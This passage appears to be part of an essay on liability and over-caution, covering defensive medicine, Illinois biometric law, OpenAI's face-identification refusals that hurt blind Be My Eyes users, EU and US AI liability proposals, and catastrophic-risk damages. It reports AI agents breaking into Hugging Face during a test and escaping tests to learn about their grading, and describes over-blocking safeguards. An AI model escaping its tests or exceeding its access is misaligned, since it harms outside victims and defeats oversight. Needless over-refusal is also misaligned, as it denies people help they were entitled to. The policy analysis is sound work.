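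*National Costs Of The Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known estimate, which puts the yearly cost of medical liability in the United States at $55.6 billion in 2008 dollars, or 2.4% of health spending. Defensive medicine made up $45.6 billion of this and malpractice payments $5.72 billion, according to California Healthline's *Medical Malpractice Tab Now Greater Than $55B Annually, Study Finds*, or about $8 of defensive medicine for every dollar paid on claims. But Mello and her co-authors warned, in a passage quoted by McKnight's, that the figures for defensive medicine depended on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations".

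Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a better test in the American military. Active-duty patients can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families can sue over either. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients on and off base, and used the families to adjust for other differences between the two settings. They also studied patients who gained the ability to sue when their base hospital closed.

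NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that when active-duty military inpatients couldn't sue, their care cost about 5% less and they had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients did worse. But active-duty patients are healthier than most people, and military doctors are more likely to earn a salary, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

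Many states cap what a jury can award for pain and suffering, which should reduce unnecessary tests if doctors order them out of fear of being sued. But *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2019) found that rates of the main imaging tests rose after states adopted caps in the 2000s. Rates of heart procedures didn't rise and probably fell. An earlier study, *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, also found that doctors "do more" for Medicare patients after caps.

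Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering awards generally reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off, though the evidence on diagnostic tests and childbirth is less clear. A hospital association paid for the work, but the review also includes contrary results.

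The conflict may arise because a cap lowers the payment without preventing the lawsuit. As Courtemanche and Garuccio point out, being sued takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and harms their reputation even if an insurer pays, and more than 70% of claims end without any payment. Military immunity removes these burdens as well as the payment. If AI deployers have similar concerns, lowering the maximum GDPR fine might not lead many of them to loosen their filters, because they would still fear an investigation and bad publicity.

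The military study shows that people facing liability can spend a lot on precautions with little visible benefit. Researchers could detect this only because hospitals record every test, and nobody keeps a comparable record of the answers that AI safeguards have made worse. The study doesn't show that liability is useless, because doctors on bases trained in a country where patients sue and may have kept habits that lawsuits created.

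### Faces and the Illinois biometric law

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give notice and get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face. People can sue and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and since a 2019 ruling they haven't needed to show any further harm. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over software that suggested names for faces in photos. In 2024 the state limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company.

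The law has clearly changed some products. In 2018 Google offered a feature in the US that matched people's selfies to faces in paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which also has a biometric law. Sony didn't sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois. Both products were available in other states, so the law is by far the most likely cause.

OpenAI's limits on identifying faces are a harder case. In 2023 GPT-4 gained the ability to interpret images. According to Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, the public version refused to identify people in photos, even famous ones, or to say whether two photos showed the same person. An OpenAI researcher told The New York Times that the model could recognise Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, so the refusals didn't simply reflect a lack of ability.

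Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* presented legal trouble over biometric consent as OpenAI's reason for holding back facial recognition. But the New York Times article it drew on, reprinted by Deccan Herald as *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, doesn't attribute that reason to OpenAI. The remark that such a feature could cause legal trouble in Illinois and Europe seems to be the reporter's own. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* mentioned concerns about privacy and bias.

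A lawsuit gives the legal explanation some support. In June 2023, shortly before the article appeared, the plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI* accused the company of breaking the Illinois law, among others. But their complaint was about how OpenAI collected data, not whether ChatGPT would name a stranger in a photo, and they dropped the case that September. OpenAI also applied the limits everywhere, so comparing states can't show the law's effect. A company might well refuse to help stalkers identify strangers even without a biometric law.

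Much of the harm fell on blind people. Be My Eyes, an app that describes the world to them, used OpenAI's model in its AI assistant. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) told users that the model might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions, and called the result "frustrating and disappointing". The app might not tell a blind user even that a friend in a photo was smiling.

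OpenAI then worked on a narrower limit that would let the app describe faces without naming anyone. This is a clear improvement because it allows harmless descriptions while still protecting strangers from being identified. The limit on naming people lasted, and OpenAI was still testing whether its o3 model would refuse to identify people in photos when it released the model in April 2025.

One advantage of a fixed sum of $1,000 is that it lets people sue over a harm that is hard to price, which HIPAA doesn't allow. But a museum app that matches selfies to paintings could owe as much for each face as an app that helps men find women they saw on a train, and a company that disappoints blind users owes nothing.

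### AI liability at the end of 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. They must also pay for medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. A privacy violation alone isn't enough for a claim.

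This directive is less likely to repeat the privacy pattern, because it treats an injury the same way whether software caused it by exposing a fact or by removing one. If a filter masked "Parkinson's" and a patient then received a harmful drug, the patient could claim against the filter's manufacturer. The manufacturer would probably blame the hospital's threshold, and the patient would still have to find out about the masking. The directive helps a little by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if a company refuses. This gives suppliers a new reason to keep records that privacy law encourages them to delete.

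The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts hearing fault-based claims presume that a company's breach of certain duties, including some in the EU's AI Act, had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped victims who couldn't explain how a model worked. But it would also have made the written duties more important, so a company that had documented every required step would have been harder to sue than one with a safer product and worse records.

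In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

This case differs usefully from most privacy enforcement because the attack was visible, investigators could trace it to OpenAI, and the victim was an outsider. A state can also sue when individual victims wouldn't bother. A remedy that required OpenAI to show that its agents could no longer escape their tests would force it to fix the problem. One that required only a written safety plan and an auditor could produce the kind of paperwork Waldman describes.

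Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective AI products under federal law. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers publish documents about the model's design and limits. The RISE Act would come closer to repeating the privacy pattern, because developers would earn protection largely by publishing documents. It might also make doctors more cautious, since they would bear more of the liability for the AI's mistakes.

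Insurance changes the incentives that all these laws create. In Shavell's account, an insurer that can observe how careful a firm is will charge careless firms more, so the firm still has a reason to take care. If the insurer can't observe this, full cover weakens that reason. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for the harm itself. This makes the firm more careful if it has enough money to pay, but if it doesn't, its victims get nothing.

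Insurers that do cover AI could easily reproduce the imbalance in privacy law. They can ask whether a hospital has a filter and a risk analysis, but checking how often the filter spoils a care plan would be much harder. They also pay nothing when an answer is merely useless, so they have no reason to ask how often that happens.

### Better ways to design liability

**Damages scaled to harm** would correct some of the odd results in HHS's settlements and give companies a reason to protect a clinical photograph more carefully than an appointment date. But Calfee and Craswell showed that damages equal to the harm can still produce too much care when the standard is vague. The threshold rule also implies that companies will mask too much under such damages if patients bear most of the harm from spoiled answers. Damages for leaks would therefore work better if companies also faced a real chance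 of paying for injuries caused by over-blocking.

**Protection for firms that follow a recognised standard** deals with vagueness directly. A federal law has provided a version of this since 2021 by requiring HHS to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. Hospitals and small clinics then know what to do and don't need to guess what a judge will think.

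The main weakness, according to Shavell's analysis, is that a firm that meets the standard escapes liability, so it has no legal reason to do anything the standard leaves out, such as researching better safeguards. To reduce this problem, a standard could require a hospital to test its filter on a sample of its own notes and keep missed names and lost medical facts below separate limits. Regulators would have to tighten both limits as filters improved.

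**A duty to report over-blocking** would make the hidden harm easier to measure. Each month, a hospital could have clinicians review 300 randomly chosen maskings and report the share that changed the medical meaning. If the true share was 10%, the monthly figure would usually be within about 3.4 percentage points of it. At a minute per masking, the review would take five hours. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, regulators could then safely penalize leaks more heavily, because they would notice if hospitals responded by masking too much.

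American law already partly addresses hospitals' fear of creating evidence against themselves. A 2005 statute generally keeps the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations out of lawsuits. Similar protection would make honest reporting more likely, but it could stop an injured patient from using the hospital's own review. A reasonable compromise would be to protect the monthly statistics and keep the patient's own records available to the court.

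The duty would work less well for public chatbots. A reviewer can see that a filter removed "Parkinson's" from a note, but may not know what a user needed from an answer the chatbot refused to give. OpenAI could still report how many chats its safeguards stop and how often reviewers think stopping them was a mistake.

**Supervision before launch** helps most when the harm would be too large, too spread out or too hard to trace for lawsuits to address. The Irish talks showed that it can work, but they were private, and a company usually knows more than its regulator. The regulator could at least require the company to submit its over-blocking results along with its privacy assessment, then publish a summary of what changed.

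Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that combining liability with regulation generally works better than relying on either alone. Regulators set rules with limited knowledge, while liability deters less when victims don't sue or firms can't pay. For a hospital filter, a sensible combination would be a basic standard checked in advance, monthly reporting, and liability for serious injuries. Meeting the standard wouldn't be a complete defence, so the hospital would still have a reason to fix faults the standard didn't cover.

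### Catastrophic risk

The strongest case for AI liability concerns harms much larger than a leaked record. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that courts should use liability to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ordinary damages can't do this because no company or insurer could pay for a disaster that killed millions, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue. Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe.

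Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm costing $1 trillion more than its developer could pay. The expected unpayable harm is $10 million. Suppose the same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. Adding $100 million to the damages in that lawsuit would raise the developer's expected liability before release by the missing $10 million. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay such awards, and would hold them liable for some harms even if they had taken reasonable care.

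Liability without fault has an important advantage over a list of required safeguards. A developer probably knows more about its models than any regulator does, and it would save money by finding a danger that nobody had thought to regulate. Liability without fault would also give the developer a reason to delay or cancel a release, whereas a standard of reasonable care might only affect how it carried out the release.

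The objections are serious too. A court would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the damages tenfold. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits their size, so judges or legislators would have to change the law. Paying for the accident itself might bankrupt a small developer, and a company that expected to go bankrupt anyway would have less reason to be careful.

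A developer that pays for all the harm its AI system causes but receives only part of the benefit may hold back a system that would do more good than harm. If a system helps researchers find a cure, for example, most of the value goes to patients. This is the argument about over-blocking on a larger scale. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, because delaying a useful system for a year is usually a smaller and more reversible loss than a disaster.

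Weil's proposal depends most on whether small accidents share their causes with large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face might be a good example of one that does, since an agent that escapes a test to learn about its grading could escape one for a worse reason. A chatbot's leak of a phone number is probably very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. If courts awarded large extra damages for the accidents that were easiest to prove, developers would concentrate on preventing those, and the rarer dangers could get less attention than before.
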